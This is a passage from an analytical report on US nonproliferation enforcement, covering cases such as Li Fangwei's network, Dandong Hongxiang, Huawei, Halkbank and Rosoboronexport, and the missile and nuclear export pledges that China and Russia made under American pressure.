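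Li's business seems to have continued without him. In May 2023 American prosecutors unsealed an indictment of Xiangjiang Qiao, an alleged employee of Li's company Sinotech Dalian, which Washington had sanctioned in 2014. They accused Qiao of supplying Iran with a dense graphite suitable for rocket nozzles and missile nose tips from at least March 2019 until September 2022. Li's younger brother, who owned 76 percent of Sinotech, reportedly told the documentary's journalists that the factory was still running.

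The indictment describes two transfers in dollars to another company in the network, each worth only several thousand. They were enough to support charges, but seizing sums that small would hardly hurt the business. Qiao was apparently still at large in July 2023.

### Dandong Hongxiang

Dandong Hongxiang Industrial Development was a trading company in Dandong, a Chinese city on the North Korean border. In September 2016, American prosecutors accused its head, Ma Xiaohong, and her top executives of using at least 22 front companies to make dollar payments for a North Korean bank. The United States had sanctioned the bank in 2009 for financing weapons-related purchases. Many of the front companies were registered in places that disclose little about company owners, such as the Seychelles and the British Virgin Islands.

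Prosecutors seized $74 million from 25 accounts at Chinese banks, almost 11 times what they had taken from Li. The banks, some of them among China's largest, all had correspondent accounts in the United States, so the U.S. government could take the money without the Chinese government's help.

Chinese police reportedly opened their own investigation of the company that month, but its outcome is unclear. A trial and prison sentences would have shown real cooperation, while a quiet settlement might have served mainly to keep the case away from American investigators, who could have asked what Chinese banks and officials knew. So the case is weak evidence that American charges can get a home government to punish a supplier.

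The seizure didn't close North Korea's route to dollars through China, and later cases show how much business remained for other intermediaries. In May 2017 American prosecutors obtained a 14-day warrant to freeze payments by another company, Dandong Zhicheng, which they accused of trading coal for sanctioned North Koreans. In 2020 they indicted North Koreans and Chinese nationals over a much larger network, which they said had moved more than $2.5 billion through over 250 front companies. That figure is a total of payments, so it isn't directly comparable to the $74 million, which was a sum held in accounts.

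### Huawei and Meng Wanzhou

Canada arrested Meng Wanzhou, Huawei's chief financial officer, in December 2018 at the request of the United States. American prosecutors accused Huawei of deceiving banks about its business in Iran. Because the case concerned sanctions on Iran generally, they did not have to show that Huawei supplied a weapons program.

Days later China detained two Canadians, Michael Kovrig and Michael Spavor, and held them on spying charges. Safeguard Defenders' *Accused of spying, another victim of China's hostage diplomacy* compares their treatment with that of an American businessman China detained in 2016. In September 2021 Meng and the prosecutors reached a deferred prosecution agreement, under which the government drops the charges if the defendant keeps to agreed terms. She flew home, and China released the two Canadians the same day.

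The case against Huawei continued, and on November 24, 2026 a Brooklyn jury found the company guilty on 10 of 12 counts, including bank fraud, sanctions violations and conspiring to steal trade secrets. Freifeld (2026), in *China's Huawei convicted in sprawling US criminal trial over Iran business*, reports that the jury acquitted it of racketeering conspiracy and conspiring to obstruct justice. Prosecutors called more than 60 witnesses over more than two months.

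Huawei disputes the conviction, according to CNA's *China's Huawei says US conviction 'without legal or factual merit'* (2026), and says it will appeal. At the end of November the court had not sentenced the company, and the main question was how much it would have to pay. Few observers expect the verdict to change much. Dexter Roberts of the Atlantic Council says in *Huawei convicted on 10 counts in U.S. trial* (Ganglani, 2026) that "Huawei has already weathered years of sanctions".

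A conviction after eight years puts little extra pressure on a company that has been on the Entity List since 2019. Pending charges can matter more if the company wants to settle. ZTE, another Chinese telecommunications company, pleaded guilty in 2017 when it faced losing its American suppliers.

### When governments cooperate, ignore or retaliate

China treated Li, Ma and Meng differently partly because they differed in value to Beijing. Differences in law or police capacity can't explain it, since all three had the same home government. Huawei is one of China's most important companies, and Meng is its founder's daughter. Li was a private trader who supplied Iran, not China. Arnold and Salisbury doubt that China or Russia would give up an agent who was buying technology for their own programs.

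But as far as outsiders know, Li was no more important to China in 2009 than in 2019, and Beijing appears to have protected or ignored him for most of that decade. If it did jail him as part of a deal, it probably did so because of what Washington offered or threatened. A home government may be willing to give up a supplier like Li but wait until it can get something in return.

A suspect's home state may also retaliate against the country that makes the arrest. China detained Canadians because Canada had acted on an American request. British officials feared that Iran would retaliate against their diplomats in Tehran over Tajik's case. A government in this position has to weigh its relations with the suspect's home state against its relations with the United States. *The Long Arm* describes Iran putting political pressure, including veiled threats, on governments that held its citizens.

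Allies often side with Washington anyway. The law review article *Allies As Collateral* attributes their general acceptance of the reach of American law to their dependence on the dollar, American data services and payment networks. But China's treatment of the two Canadians gives other allies a reason to let a wanted executive pass through their airports without an arrest.

### Charges without a trial

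Prosecutors are often reluctant to charge someone they don't expect to catch, but the usual argument for doing so is that charges can hinder a suspect even if he is never tried. A wanted trader can't safely attend a trade fair in Europe, inspect machinery in Japan or meet a banker in Singapore. A reward may also make him suspicious of his partners.

Criminal charges can also help by exposing the companies in a network. Qiao's indictment named Lexing International Trade, a Chinese company that open sources had not previously linked to Li's network, and banks could then look for its payments. The complaint against Dandong Hongxiang exposed a system of front companies whose bankers may not have known that the companies were connected.

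The size of these benefits depends on the business. A travel ban hurts an agent who needs to buy American or Japanese equipment in person much more than a manufacturer who ships Chinese graphite from Dalian. Exposure also works only for a time, because the network can register new companies. In another Belfer Center case, American agents caught Nicholas Kaiga, a Belgian who shipped aluminum tubes to Iran, but they couldn't reach the Iranian who controlled the companies in the United Arab Emirates and Malaysia, so he was free to replace Kaiga.

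Publicizing charges can also make an arrest less likely, because a suspect who knows about them has a strong reason to stay in his home country. Prosecutors can keep the indictment sealed and send a Red Notice to only a few trusted governments, but then banks don't learn the names of his companies. Prosecutors therefore have to decide whether they are more likely to catch him or to disrupt his business by exposing it.

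The Belfer Center study describes this kind of enforcement as "not an unlimited resource". Like Lew and Nephew, it warns that overuse could push other countries away from the dollar, and it notes that China and Russia had already developed their own payment systems. When banks cut off a whole risky country, they also stop seeing suspicious payments there, and American investigators stop hearing about them.

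Arnold and Salisbury (2019), in *Going it Alone*, add that prosecuting foreigners in this way gives their governments less reason to carry out Resolution 1540, the Security Council's demand that states control weapons-related exports. China similarly warned after Li was charged in 2014 that the charges would harm cooperation on nonproliferation. But Beijing had done little about Li before then, so it isn't clear how much cooperation there was to lose. *The Long Arm* cites a study of 30 countries which found that limited capacity helps explain why governments fail to carry out the resolution, so resentment of American prosecutors is unlikely to be the main reason that a poor country has no export control office.

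The warning about the dollar is harder to dismiss, even though the study doesn't measure how much weapons trade has moved to other currencies. American prosecutors were able to charge Li for selling Chinese goods to Iran because he took payment in dollars, so a supplier who has followed his case can ask for yuan instead.

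## State-owned companies: when a company measure is a measure against the state

Li Fangwei was a private trader, so the penalties on his companies did very little harm to the Chinese government. But the arms exporters NORINCO and CPMIEC belong to the Chinese state. When a government owns the exporter, it bears part of any penalty and can usually end the sales by telling the managers to stop.

State ownership changes the calculation for Belmark, the invented country that could police its missile trade but doesn't want to. Suppose Belmark's government owns 80 percent of the company that makes the missile parts, and a US listing would cost the company $500 million. The government's share of the loss would be $400 million. It can stop the trade without inspectors, so it would give up only the sales, which it values at $150 million. Belmark will therefore order the company to stop if it thinks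 the chance of a listing is above 37.5 percent ($150 million divided by $400 million), even if nobody threatens the country with a tariff. If the company were private, a listing would cost the government little more than some lost taxes.

But a government can also keep its company going with loans and military orders long after a private owner would have closed it. Belmark still bears the company's losses, but the managers keep their jobs and have less reason to fear the next listing.

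### The Helms amendment

The US missile sanctions of 1990 apply to a foreign "person", which can be an individual, a company or a government body that operates as a business. For non-market economies, a provision often called the Helms amendment defines "person" much more broadly. Under Title 22 of the U.S. Code, the term then covers all government activities to develop or produce missile technology, and all those affecting electronics, space systems and military aircraft. A sale by one state missile maker can therefore bring penalties on state electronics factories that had no part in it.

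Congress first wrote this definition for countries where it might be impossible to tell which government body had made a sale. In 1991 it changed the wording to cover non-market economies, except former members of the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led military alliance. Since then, the broader penalty has applied even when the US government knows which company sold the missiles. Congress also narrowed "aircraft" to "military aircraft", which left out the trade in airliners.

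Under the U.S. Code's *Transfers of missile equipment or technology by foreign persons*, the penalties depend on what the company sold. For less sensitive parts and materials, the company loses missile-related US government contracts and export licenses for two years. For complete long-range missiles and their main components, it loses all US government contracts and all licenses for American military goods for at least two years. If the sale also contributed substantially to a missile program in a country outside the Missile Technology Control Regime, the President must ban imports of the company's products.

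Suppose Belmark has a non-market economy. Each year, its missile company sells $50 million of goods other than missiles in the United States, and its state electronics factories sell $2 billion. An import ban on the missile company alone would cover $50 million of trade. Under the Helms amendment, the ban would also cover the electronics factories, bringing the total to at least $2.05 billion, so it would be closer to a tariff on the country than to a penalty on a company.

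American importers would bear some of that cost, which makes the threat harder to carry out. A director of the CIA's Nonproliferation Center, quoted by Salisbury and Jones, warned that inflexible laws could make officials behave like a "defense attorney working to undermine the evidence". Critics accused the Clinton administration of something similar in 1993, when it sanctioned China under the lighter category even though press reports had described complete missiles.

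The President can avoid this choice by waiving the sanctions if a waiver is "essential to the national security" and Congress has had 45 working days' notice. Washington may have used this waiver in January 2022, when it sanctioned the First Academy of the China Aerospace Science and Technology Corporation, the Fourth Academy of the China Aerospace Science and Industry Corporation (CASIC) and the arms trader Poly Technologies. Grevatt (2022) describes the targets as subsidiaries of three of China's biggest defense-technology firms. The penalties came from the heavier category and included a two-year import ban. But they covered only the three organizations and their sub-units and successors, according to the State Department's *Imposition of Missile Proliferation Sanctions on Three Entities* (2022).

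On the same day, the State Department published a second notice, *Waiver of Missile Proliferation Sanctions Against Foreign Persons* (2022). The decision itself remained secret, and the notice did not name the beneficiaries. The waiver most likely spared the rest of China's state electronics and space industries, which the Helms amendment would otherwise have covered. If so, Washington had to suspend part of its own law to keep sanctions on specific companies from becoming sanctions on China.

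### From state companies to private traders

Salisbury and Jones sorted the Chinese targets of US nonproliferation sanctions from 1990 to 2014 into state-owned companies, their subsidiaries and private firms. They worked from official notices, left out Hong Kong and Macau, and counted companies run by the same person as a single target.

In the peak years of 1993 and 1997, fairly similar numbers of state-owned parent companies, their subsidiaries and private firms were sanctioned. After 2002 the number of sanctioned parent companies fell, and from 2009 to 2014 it was almost zero. Sanctions on their subsidiaries also declined, though less steadily. Sanctions on private firms did not show a similar decline, but many of the later ones concerned Li Fangwei's network, which partly explains the shift to private traders.

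State companies had sold complete missiles and production lines, while private firms mostly sold parts and dual-use technology. In 2015 Thomas Countryman, an assistant secretary of state, told the Senate that Chinese state-owned companies were "out of the business of proliferating technology to North Korea and Iran".

Salisbury and Jones caution that their figures also reflect American politics. The Clinton administration preferred diplomatic protests to sanctions. After John Bolton, who had greatly increased the use of sanctions, left the State Department, officials turned more to the Treasury's financial sanctions, partly because they were easier to impose.

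A general loss of interest in sanctions should have reduced the numbers for private firms as well, so it can't easily explain why sanctions on the state-owned parents nearly disappeared. But Washington may have become more reluctant to penalize large state companies, since doing so causes a bigger dispute with Beijing than penalizing a small trader. The data can't rule this out.

Shipping records give another reason for caution. Lincy (2021) told a *Hearing on "China's Nuclear Forces"* that Wuhan Sanjiang, a CASIC subsidiary, shipped defense-related goods in 2014 to Pakistan's National Development Complex, which develops ballistic missiles. In 2017 it sent parts suitable for missile transporters and launchers to another Pakistani organization with ties to the country's nuclear and missile work. So at least one state company was still supplying a missile program when such companies had almost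 disappeared from the sanctions data. Countryman may still have been right, because he spoke only of North Korea and Iran.

### Why the state companies changed

Part of the shift reflects changes in China's economy. Salisbury and Jones cite figures showing that China's state-owned and state-controlled industrial companies fell from 64,700 in 1998 to 20,300 in 2010, while private ones rose from 10,700 to 272,300. The state's share of the combined total dropped from 86 percent to 7 percent. Even if each company had been as likely to sell to Iran as before, private sellers would have become much more common. But the growth of private companies doesn't explain why the large state suppliers almost disappeared from the data, since the main arms exporters survived the reforms.

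China's new export control laws fit the timing better, because the decline began in 2002, the year China adopted them. But the laws also applied to private firms, which did not improve. Enforcement was also light. Salisbury and Jones found public reports of penalties in only five cases, all between 2004 and 2008, so few managers can have stopped selling for fear of a Chinese fine.

State managers also paid attention to the laws because the Communist Party controlled their careers. In 2013, 27 heads of state companies sat on the party's Central Committee. This could explain why the laws changed state companies more than private ones. It would also fit the shipments to Pakistan, a close partner that Beijing had less reason to cut off than Iran or North Korea. But party control doesn't guarantee obedience. Salisbury and Jones note that some party officials use company posts mainly to advance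 themselves, and that military interests can outweigh nonproliferation policy.

Fear of losing American business seems to matter even without party control. Among private Chinese companies, those with strong American business ties or American owners often had the most rigorous programs for checking exports. A 2003 survey of more than 500 Chinese companies found that larger ones took more interest in compliance, but found no link between that interest and state or private ownership. The survey covered corporate responsibility in general, so it is weak evidence about missile sales.

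The large state exporters had American sales to lose, and their managers depended on the party. Neither may be true of a small private trader, so the improvement among state companies is a poor guide to how such a trader would respond to sanctions.

### Rosoboronexport

Rosoboronexport, Russia's state arms exporter, had been under US sanctions since 2006, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *State Department Lifts Sanctions Against Russian Entities* (2010). In October 2008, the United States penalized it again under INKSNA. The State Department's *Iran, North Korea and Syria Nonproliferation Act Sanctions (Taken Question)* included the usual assurance that the penalties did not apply to any government.

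The Russian government treated the sanctions as its own concern. When Secretary of State Hillary Clinton visited Moscow in March 2010, Prime Minister Vladimir Putin and other officials privately asked about lifting sanctions on Russian organizations accused of helping Iran's weapons programs, according to The Moscow Times' *U.S. Lifts Sanctions Linked to Iran*. The United States wanted Russia's support for new UN sanctions on Iran. It lifted the penalties on Rosoboronexport on May 21, days after announcing that it had that support, according to AFP's *US lifts sanctions on Russians accused of arms sales to Iran* (2010). The Security Council approved the UN sanctions on June 9.

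State Department spokesman P.J. Crowley denied that this was a trade but acknowledged that the two decisions were "connected". He said Russia had changed its approach to Iran, citing the S-300 air defense missiles that Iran had ordered and Russia had not delivered. These were reasons to reward Russia, but they did not show that Rosoboronexport had reformed. In January its head had called Iran a valuable customer and said no international agreement barred Russia from selling it arms.

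The concession was small, because the two-year penalties from 2008 would have expired that October anyway. Export Law Blog (2010) called them largely symbolic, since Rosoboronexport probably had little American business to lose. Those losses can hardly have changed Russian policy by themselves. The sanctions may have been more useful to Washington as something it could offer to remove.

Russia formally suspended the S-300 contract in September 2010 but lifted its ban on deliveries in April 2015, according to TASS. The Arms Control Association reports that the United States opposed the sale but conceded that it broke neither the Iran nuclear deal nor the relevant UN resolution.

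The United States penalized Rosoboronexport again in September 2015 and March 2017, without publicly identifying the transfers that prompted the penalties. The State Department's *Imposition of Nonproliferation Measures Against Rosoboronexport* (2017) made exceptions for US needs, allowing maintenance contracts for Mi-17 helicopters used by Afghan security forces and the purchase of a sensor to check Russia's compliance with the Open Skies Treaty. A ban on buying from a state arms exporter can also hurt the state that imposes it.

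### Halkbank

Criminal charges raise a further problem, because one country's courts usually can't try another country's government. The prosecution of Halkbank, a Turkish bank majority-owned by Turkey's sovereign wealth fund, tested whether state-owned companies have the same protection.

In October 2019 American prosecutors charged Halkbank with fraud, money laundering and conspiring to evade sanctions on Iran. They accused it of moving $20 billion in restricted Iranian funds, partly by converting oil revenue into gold and faking records of food shipments. Although the case concerned oil money rather than weapons parts, a state-owned arms exporter could make many of the same immunity arguments as Halkbank.

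The bank lost those arguments. In *Turkiye Halk Bankasi A.S. v. United States* (2023), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the 1976 law giving foreign states immunity covers only civil cases. It left an appeals court to decide whether older, judge-made rules protected the bank. *The Second Circuit's Halkbank III Decision* (Capers and El Koury, 2025) explains that the appeals court found no immunity for a state-owned company's commercial activity. The appeals court also deferred to the executive branch, which had shown its opposition to immunity by bringing the charges. Halkbank argued that Turkey had made it the sole holder of Iran's oil proceeds and that Turkey would benefit from the scheme, but the judges considered the transactions commercial. In October 2025 the Supreme Court let the decision stand.

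A state arms agency might have a better defense. The appeals court said that acts concerning the armed forces or diplomacy can qualify for immunity, and an agency that sends missiles to an ally could claim that the shipment concerns both. Capers and El Koury note that the court did not decide whether a company is immune when the executive branch prosecutes it for governmental activity. Strong evidence that a government was responsible for a sale could therefore make the seller harder to convict.

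Halkbank never went to trial. In March 2026 it signed a deferred prosecution agreement that barred it from transactions benefiting Iran and required an outside review of its compliance. It paid nothing and admitted no wrongdoing. The judge, Richard Berman, asked the government to explain the deal after a group representing terrorism victims objected, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Deal With Halkbank Questioned by Judge, Terror Victim Group* (2026). On June 17 he dismissed the charges, and prosecutors can't bring them again, according to the law firm Willkie's *U.S. authorities dismiss fraud, money laundering, and sanctions charges against Halkbank* (2026).

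In a declaration quoted in Courthouse News' *US drops case against Turkish bank charged with laundering billions to Iran*, prosecutors wrote that a commitment to resolve the case had been "an important component" of talks with Turkey over a ceasefire in Gaza. BNP Paribas, by contrast, had to pay its fine in 2014 despite the French government's objections. Two cases can't show that state ownership made the difference, especially since Turkey could offer help that Washington wanted. But Halkbank's case shows that a government can win the legal argument over immunity and still drop the charges as part of a diplomatic bargain.

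### An arm of the state or a company it tolerates

Before penalizing a state-owned company, the enforcing state needs to know whether the company's government wanted the sale or merely failed to prevent it. Ownership mostly helps show whether the government could have stopped the sale. The US Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act of 1976 counts a company as part of a foreign state if the state directly owns most of it. That test is a useful starting point, but it can miss a subsidiary several layers down, and it doesn't show that any official approved a particular sale.

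It also matters who appoints the managers, and especially what happens to them once the government has seen evidence of a sale. A minister who could dismiss the responsible manager but promotes him has, in effect, accepted the sale. Lincy traces the founding of Poly Technologies in 1984 to joint investment by the Chinese military and a state investment group. The company later negotiated the sale of 36 ballistic missiles to Saudi Arabia. Chinese military personnel helped to maintain and operate the missiles, so the Chinese government couldn't plausibly blame the sale on a rogue exporter.

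Most sales leave less obvious evidence, so an export license is often the best proof of approval. American missile sanctions law partly reflects this by generally exempting sales that a member of the Missile Technology Control Regime has lawfully authorized. A missing license proves less, because the company may have deceived the licensing office or the product may have been an ordinary industrial part that needed no license.

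The last thing to check is who profited. Payments to the treasury or the defense ministry suggest the company acted as an arm of the state, while a secret commission suggests an employee was working for himself. But a government may also approve an unprofitable sale to gain influence with the buyer.

These signs can conflict. Suppose a sales manager at Belmark's missile company ships gyroscopes without a license and keeps the commission. The government owns 80 percent of the company but may know nothing about the sale, so Washington could reasonably give it the evidence and see whether it dismisses and prosecutes him. If instead the defense ministry licensed the shipment and the treasury took the profit, listing the company would penalize Belmark's government, and Washington should tell that government what it must do to get the listing lifted.

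## Did penalties on supplier governments work? China and Russia

The United States rarely penalized China or Russia as a whole for selling weapons technology. More often it sanctioned particular companies and also withheld something their government wanted, such as satellites, export loans or a place on the space station. It usually told the government how to get the restrictions lifted. The bargains that followed show how both governments responded when they had something to lose themselves.

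Medeiros's doctoral thesis, *Integrating a Rising Power into Global Nonproliferation Regimes* (2002), covers the Chinese cases in most detail. It draws on interviews with American and Chinese officials who took part in the talks.

### Satellites for missile pledges

In 1988 Washington agreed to let Chinese rockets launch American-made satellites. Each launch would earn China $15 million to $30 million, which American officials hoped would replace some of its income from missile sales. The agreement also gave the United States a benefit it could withdraw as a penalty.

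In June 1991 the Bush administration sanctioned two Chinese state companies, CPMIEC and China Great Wall, for exporting M-11 missile technology to Pakistan. It also blocked new exports of satellites and fast computers to China, including about $30 million in pending computer sales. To get the sanctions lifted, China had to promise publicly to follow the Missile Technology Control Regime.

The losses were small for a country of China's size, though its rocket companies still depended largely on American satellites. China had more to lose in Congress, where many members wanted to make normal tariffs on Chinese goods conditional on China's human rights record and weapons exports. In 1992, shortly before a close vote on such conditions, China called off the sale of a small nuclear reactor to Iran. American officials said at the time that China would feel free to revive the sale if Congress imposed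 the conditions.

China gave the missile pledge in November 1991, when Secretary of State James Baker visited Beijing. Washington asked for it in writing, received a letter in February 1992 and lifted the sanctions that month.

China then canceled a contract to sell M-9 missiles to Syria. But in November 1992 it shipped 34 M-11s to Pakistan, according to testimony by Gordon Oehler, a former head of the CIA's Nonproliferation Center. China denied this. It could also argue that the pledge didn't cover the M-11, because the regime applies to missiles that can carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometers, and China advertised the M-11 as carrying 800 kilograms only 290 kilometers. With a lighter warhead, the missile could fly farther. Baker had told Congress that the pledge covered the M-11, but he conceded years later that it probably didn't.

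China had other reasons besides the sanctions to make the pledge. Baker was the first senior American official to visit publicly since China's violent crackdown on the Tiananmen Square protests in 1989. Deng Xiaoping, China's leader, wanted to end the country's isolation and restart his economic reforms, and a deal with Washington helped him against conservative rivals. Medeiros thinks China probably sent the M-11s to Pakistan in retaliation for the $5.8 billion sale of F-16 fighters to Taiwan that President Bush had approved two months earlier.

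In August 1993 the Clinton administration sanctioned ten Chinese organizations over the M-11s, and satellite exports stalled again. China refused to negotiate. The administration then released two satellites and approved the sale of a supercomputer, which persuaded China to resume talks in January 1994 but achieved little else. The talks sped up only after June, when President Clinton stopped making normal tariffs conditional on human rights. In October China promised not to export any ground-to-ground missile "inherently capable" of reaching the regime's thresholds, whatever its advertised range, and the United States agreed to lift the sanctions.

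The sanctions gave Washington something to trade, but dropping the threat to end China's normal tariffs over human rights seems to have done more to produce the agreement. While China still faced that threat, relief from missile sanctions was worth less to it.

Lincy testified that major confirmed transfers of nuclear-capable missiles ended after China's pledges, though there are reports of a sale to Saudi Arabia in 2007. But Chinese companies helped Pakistan build a factory for its own version of the M-11. The factory was arguably worth more to Pakistan than another shipment, since it could keep making missiles. In 1995 Chinese diplomats told Washington that their pledge had never included the regime's list of controlled equipment and materials.

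### Ring magnets and export loans

A subsidiary of China's state nuclear corporation sold Pakistan 5,000 ring magnets for the centrifuges that enrich uranium. When the sale became public in early 1996, it raised the possibility of a much larger penalty. If the Chinese government had knowingly helped Pakistan's program, the 1994 nuclear law might have required the President to cancel $10 billion in Export-Import Bank loan guarantees for American companies doing business in China.

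Before deciding whether to impose sanctions, the State Department acted for three months as if they were already in force and approved no Export-Import Bank loans for projects in China. Chinese diplomats never formally admitted the sale, and argued that ring magnets were not on any control list China had accepted. But on May 11 China publicly promised not to assist nuclear facilities that were closed to international inspectors, and confirmed privately that this covered ring magnets. Washington then decided against sanctions, saying it had no evidence that the central government had knowingly aided Pakistan's weapons program.

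The full penalty would have cost China much less than $10 billion, because China could have borrowed elsewhere. If the interest rate on other loans had been one percentage point higher, for example, China would have paid about $100 million more a year to borrow $10 billion. American exporters would have lost orders too, so Washington had its own reason to settle.

China kept this promise better than its missile pledges. It spent the next year and a half writing new rules on nuclear exports. According to Lincy, China's state companies now require international safeguards when they transfer fissile material or equipment for producing it. American officials still worried that Chinese scientists working on Pakistan's civilian reactors might be helping its weapons program.

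The best rival explanation is that China was already moving this way. It had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992, partly because some Chinese experts feared that Japan or Taiwan might build a bomb. Its nuclear industry wanted American reactor technology, which it couldn't get without stronger controls. The sale had also embarrassed the Foreign Ministry, whose officials said privately that they hadn't known about it. Medeiros thinks the American threat made China move faster and further than it otherwise would have.

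### Taiwan and the pledge of 2000

Offering satellite launches was less effective in later talks about missiles. In early 1998 the United States asked China for strict controls on missile technology and offered in return more satellite launches, a blanket waiver of the satellite restrictions imposed after Tiananmen, and support for joining the missile regime. China refused. Medeiros thinks American officials had misjudged the problem, which Beijing had come to see mostly as a dispute about American arms sales to Taiwan.

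China conceded more when Taiwan was part of the bargain. Around a summit in October 1997, it agreed to stop selling Iran anti-ship cruise missiles after delivering about 150 of 400. The missiles' range was too short for the Missile Technology Control Regime to cover them. Clinton privately assured President Jiang Zemin that the United States did not support Taiwan's independence. In June 1998 Clinton repeated this publicly in China, and China pledged to block exports that could help India or Pakistan build nuclear-capable missiles.

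By late 1998, however, Chinese companies were increasing their help to Pakistan's missile program, according to Gary Samore, who worked on nonproliferation at the White House. India's nuclear tests in May of that year may have been one reason. Relations with Washington worsened in 1999, when NATO accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and China suspended all arms control talks.

When the talks resumed in 2000, Washington threatened sanctions more severe than those of 1991 or 1993. In November China promised not to help any country develop ballistic missiles that could carry nuclear weapons. It also promised to publish export controls on missile technology. The State Department waived sanctions over past Chinese sales to Iran and Pakistan and agreed to reopen talks on satellite launches.

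The timing suggests another explanation. China wanted good relations with the next American president, and US negotiators warned that an unresolved missile dispute would make this difficult. A Chinese official involved in the talks said that pressure for a deal was far greater within China than from the United States.

Nine months later, American newspapers reported that a Chinese machinery exporter had sent missile components to Pakistan. China called the allegation groundless but also argued that the pledge didn't apply to contracts signed before November 2000. In September 2001 the United States sanctioned the company and stopped issuing new licenses for satellite launches in China.

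### The export control laws of 2002

In the second half of 2002 China published the missile controls it had promised, along with rules for other weapons-related goods. Before then it had relied on unpublished administrative orders. Lieggi (2010) found in *From Proliferator to Model Citizen* that the new rules brought China's system into line with international standards, at least on paper.

American pressure was probably one cause, since China had promised the missile rules in exchange for a waiver. Lieggi also credits China's growing belief that the spread of these weapons threatened its own security, and its leaders' wish to appear responsible. Economic reform may have been another cause. Salisbury and Jones explain that the old system allowed only certain state companies to export sensitive goods. Once reform had opened this trade to private companies, Beijing could no longer control it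 by instructing a few state firms, so it would have needed written rules even without American pressure.

China's enforcement was much weaker than its rules. The licensing department had only eight to ten people on the job in 2010, no more than in 2004. Between 2003 and 2006, the State Department sanctioned about 20 Chinese entities, largely over trade with Iran. China applied to join the Missile Technology Control Regime in 2004, but doubts about its enforcement kept it out. Lieggi saw slow improvement, however, in the few cases China made public.

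Medeiros's thesis, which ends before the 2002 laws, separates changes that China probably wouldn't have made without the United States from changes that the United States only sped up or broadened. Most of the missile pledges fall in the first group, and most of the nuclear changes fall in the second. China kept the missile pledges less well. Medeiros concludes that lasting change depended most on whether China accepted the principle behind a rule. Few Chinese officials accepted that missiles were as dangerous as nuclear weapons, and many thought the missile regime was unfair because China had no part in writing it.

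This is discouraging for country measures because American pressure seems to have been most necessary for the promises that China was least likely to keep. However, the negotiators Medeiros interviewed may have overestimated their own influence, and Washington pressed China throughout the period, so there is no comparison without pressure. Gill and Medeiros, in *Foreign and Domestic Influences on China's Arms Control and Nonproliferation Policies*, also note that in the 1990s China signed three major arms control treaties it had criticized for years, which looks like a broader change in policy than any one threat could explain. Medeiros's later book still gives American diplomacy "a significant and enduring role", according to the summary in Rising Powers Initiative's *Reluctant Restraint*.

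### Rocket engines for India

Russia gave way faster than China in its first big dispute, but Washington offered it much more. In 1991 Glavkosmos, the commercial arm of the Russian space industry, agreed to provide India with two rocket engines and related technology, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Russia Transfer of Missiles, Missile Technology and Submarines Reported by the Press*. India wanted the engines to launch satellites, but Washington said the deal was inconsistent with the missile regime.

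In May 1992 the United States sanctioned Glavkosmos and India's space agency. FAS's *U.S. Sanctions Imposed on Russian, Indian Space Groups* (1992), a copy of the official announcement, describes a two-year ban on licensed American exports to them, imports from them and US government contracts with them. American officials told both governments that ending the deal could lead to a waiver.

The Russian government resisted at first. Down To Earth's *Ban without teeth* (1993) reported that President Boris Yeltsin, on a visit to Delhi, said he saw no reason to stop supplying the engines. Washington then offered the government things it wanted. If Russia followed the missile regime, it would get access to the commercial satellite market and a role in the US space station, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Russians Up in Arms About Cancellation of Rocket Deal*. Dybvik (1993), in *Rocket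 Engine Sale Stalls Russian Premier's Visit*, reported that the dispute was delaying both space cooperation and a trip to the United States by Prime Minister Viktor Chernomyrdin.

In July 1993 Russia agreed to follow the regime starting in November. It would sell India finished engines but no further technology or production facilities. Glavkosmos objected, but the government went ahead. In September the United States announced that Russia would join the space station program, and it agreed to pay Russia $400 million for its cooperation.

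The Week's *The Indo-Soviet cryogenic engine deal and MTCR* (2026) puts the Indian contract at $120 million, while Squassoni and Smith's *The Iran Nonproliferation Act and the International Space Station* (2005) says the sale was potentially worth $400 million. Even at the higher figure, the station money matched the whole contract, and Russia could still sell the engines. According to the Takshashila Institution's *India Russia Space Cooperation*, Russia eventually supplied seven engines and a unit for ground tests, but India didn't get the technology.

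The money is the best alternative explanation, since the sanctions had been in place for over a year without stopping the deal. Some of the cooperation might also have gone ahead without the dispute. *US-Russian Cooperation in Human Spaceflight* (Millar, 2001) describes the station invitation as the centerpiece of a wider set of space agreements with Russia, and nonproliferation was only part of Washington's motive. But American negotiators made the offer conditional, and Russia accepted the condition against its exporter's wishes.

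Russia formally joined the missile regime in 1995. A year later, reports emerged that Russian organizations were helping Iran's missile program with training, materials, and technology for guidance systems and engines.

### The ban on space station payments

Congress responded to the help for Iran by passing a bill that threatened Russia with mandatory sanctions. Clinton vetoed it in June 1998. In mid-July, while Congress was considering whether to override the veto, Moscow began investigating seven organizations for illegal exports to Iran. Clinton sanctioned all seven and averted the override, but reports of Russian help continued.

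Two years later, Congress passed the Iran Nonproliferation Act of 2000, the original version of INKSNA. Section 6 barred US payments for the space station to the Russian space agency or any other part of the Russian government. NASA had paid Russia about $800 million for station work from 1994 to 1998, or $160 million a year.

To lift the ban, the President had to certify that Russia's policy was to oppose proliferation to Iran, that Russia was making a sustained effort to prevent transfers, and that neither the space agency nor any organization under it had made such transfers for at least a year. Neither Clinton nor George W. Bush ever made that certification.

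Some evidence suggests that the ban helped. The State Department said Yuri Koptev, the head of Russia's space agency, had tightened security at many of its organizations. Russia also updated its export control lists and gave its export control department enforcement powers in 2002. But a State Department official credited the legal changes to cooperation with the United States rather than directly to the ban. The CIA reported that in 2003 Russian entities were still supplying Iran with missile goods and know-how, and said lax enforcement remained a serious concern. US intelligence reported continuing supplies in 2006 as well, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Extending NASA's Exemption from the Iran, North Korea, and Syria Nonproliferation Act* (2008).

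The ban penalized the space agency for things it couldn't control. Squassoni and Smith note that critics also blamed Russia's defense and atomic energy ministries for transfers to Iran, and neither ministry depended on the station money. Even after stopping every improper sale by its own factories, the space agency would have received nothing if the President judged that the rest of the government wasn't doing enough. Russia also had a contract worth at least $800 million to finish a nuclear power reactor in Iran. That sale was legal, but it gave Moscow a strong reason to stay on good terms with Tehran.

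At first the ban had little effect on the United States. A 1996 agreement required Russia to provide 11 Soyuz spacecraft for the station at no charge to NASA. These carried crews and stayed docked as lifeboats. The last was due to return to Earth in April 2006. By then NASA had canceled its own lifeboat, lost the shuttle Columbia and made plans to retire the remaining shuttles in 2010. American astronauts could no longer stay on the station for long without Russian help, and Russia wanted to be paid for that help.

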